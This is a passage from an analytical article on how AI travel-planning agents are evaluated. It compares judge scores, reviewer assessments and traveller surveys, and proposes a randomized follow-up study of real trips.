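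The training judge was much stricter than the annotators. On the real requests, it passed 62.77% of the 32B agent's itineraries, up from 50.03% after imitation training. If the judge's figure and the annotators' figure describe the same set of plans, the two disagreed on at least 20% of them. The offline tests can't show which was right, because the same judge grades them.

DiDi's staff also look for failures in the live service and fix them by changing the prompts or retraining the model. These fixes may account for some of the 82.58%.

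### What the 50-case study adds

Ning and colleagues had reviewers assess plans for 50 real requests to compare stages of training. Reviewers passed 38% of the untrained 32B model's plans, 66% after imitation training and 82% after reinforcement learning. DiDi's product manager and annotation team set the criteria, and the travellers who made the requests didn't rate the plans, although the paper calls this a user study.

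Imitation again made the larger difference, adding 14 passing plans out of 50, while reinforcement learning added eight. With so few cases, a gain of eight is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

The results on factual errors are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Up to 50% of plans from the untrained and imitation-trained models contained factual errors, compared with under 20% after reinforcement learning. The live figure is similar, with 15.58% of itineraries failing the criterion on invented facts. A plausible reason for the drop is that DeepTravel's reward penalises invented fares, whereas imitation training never penalises the model for facts it invents.

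The size of the improvement is uncertain. If 66% of the imitation-trained 32B model's plans met all seven criteria, at most 34% could have contained a factual error. The 50% error rate may therefore apply to the untrained model, or the reviewers may again have applied some criteria to only part of the sample. Even after training, roughly one live itinerary in six contained a factual error, which is still a high rate for a business traveller with a meeting to reach.

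The reviewers also found that imitation alone did little to make plans fit personal preferences. Only the traveller can say whether a plan suits them, but researchers usually use a model's or a third person's judgement instead. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate how well plans fitted a user's profile and request. The plans' average score rose from 40% to 87% when the planner could see the profile as well as the request.

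Three people rated 100 plans on the same scale, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a weighted kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). But Nimasha and colleagues had deliberately made these plans more or less personalised, so the differences were easy to see, whereas plans in a GRPO group are much more alike. As with Trip+, the raters also had only a profile of the traveller, not the traveller's own opinion.

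### What travellers say they want from AI

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people want AI to help with a trip but don't want it to plan the whole thing. In Mews' *Travelers want AI to track room rates, not plan their itinerary* (2026), 63% of respondents would let AI watch hotel prices and 56% would let it translate, but only 44% would let it plan their itinerary. Augustin's *Nya studier avslöjar* (2026) reports that the survey covered 3,250 travellers in eight countries. Mews sells software to hotels, so it has an interest in the subject. Its technology chief told Augustin that even AI that works well can feel intrusive if it takes over a task guests want to be part of.

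Other surveys find a similar gap between advice and decisions:

| Survey | Open to using AI for research or ideas | Would let AI book |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 members of a hotel loyalty programme, November 2026 | 81% expect to use AI for their trips | 4% |
| Travellers in a report from September 2026 | 71% are comfortable with AI generating initial ideas | About 50% |

The first row comes from ATC News' *GLOBAL HOTEL ALLIANCE REVEALS THE NEW TRAVELLER MINDSET IN 2027* (2026) and the second from Webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (2026). The two booking figures differ so much that the question wording or the choice of respondents must matter a great deal, so neither is a reliable estimate of how many people would let an agent book a trip.

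Figures on actual use are lower. The airline association IATA surveyed more than 10,000 passengers in 2026 and found that 49% had used AI to plan travel, according to the Israeli news report *כך הבינה המלאכותית תשנה את הדרך שבה אנחנו נופשים בקרוב* (Walla). Passengers had used it to search for flights to a particular destination (21%), find the cheapest flights (19%) and get ideas (17%). NYU SPS's *Hotels Enter the Ask and Book Era* (2026) reports that 37% of travellers plan and book with language models built into travel sites. None of these figures measures whether people liked the results.

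The surveys suggest that itinerary rewards undervalue some things, such as price. Price features prominently both in what people want and in what they use AI for, yet TripScore's budget measure uses hotel stars and leaves out the total cost. DeepTravel's annotators checked prices, but also compared them with the employer's travel policy, which may not match what the traveller would choose.

Rewarding an agent for leaving travellers in control of their plans is harder. A traveller who wants ideas might be happiest with three possible day trips and a free afternoon, but TripScore's density rule penalises a day with less than four hours of activity. A builder could let users choose between a finished plan and a set of options, and score each with its own rubric. Recording which parts of a plan users keep would also help, because someone who keeps two suggestions out of ten could then count as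 partly satisfied.

### What happens on the trip

None of these studies or surveys followed travellers through a trip, so they can't show whether people who accepted a plan from the GRPO model missed fewer trains, skipped fewer stops or enjoyed themselves more than they would have with another plan.

Trip.com or DiDi could test whether higher rewards mean plans that travellers prefer and use by randomly assigning consenting users to the SFT model or the GRPO model and contacting them after they return. The companies could ask travellers which stops they visited, what they changed and why, and how they would rate the plan now. Travel-Sim already compares a planned day with a simulated one, and the same comparison would work with the traveller's actual day.

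The study would need a large but feasible number of plans. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.2 between models takes about 400 responses per model. If users accept 16% of plans and complete a survey for one in ten of those they accept, collecting 400 responses takes about 25,000 plans per model.

The analysis should count every plan offered, because people who accept a plan are not a random group. Suppose two models each offer 1,000 plans:

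| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted plans | 70 | 160 |
| Good trips | 56 | 112 |
| Bad trips | 14 | 48 |
| Good trips as a share of accepted plans | 80% | 70% |

Model A has the higher average rating among people who used its plans, but model B leads to twice as many good trips and more than three times as many bad ones. Which model serves travellers better depends on how trips went for people who didn't accept a plan, so the researchers would need to survey them too.
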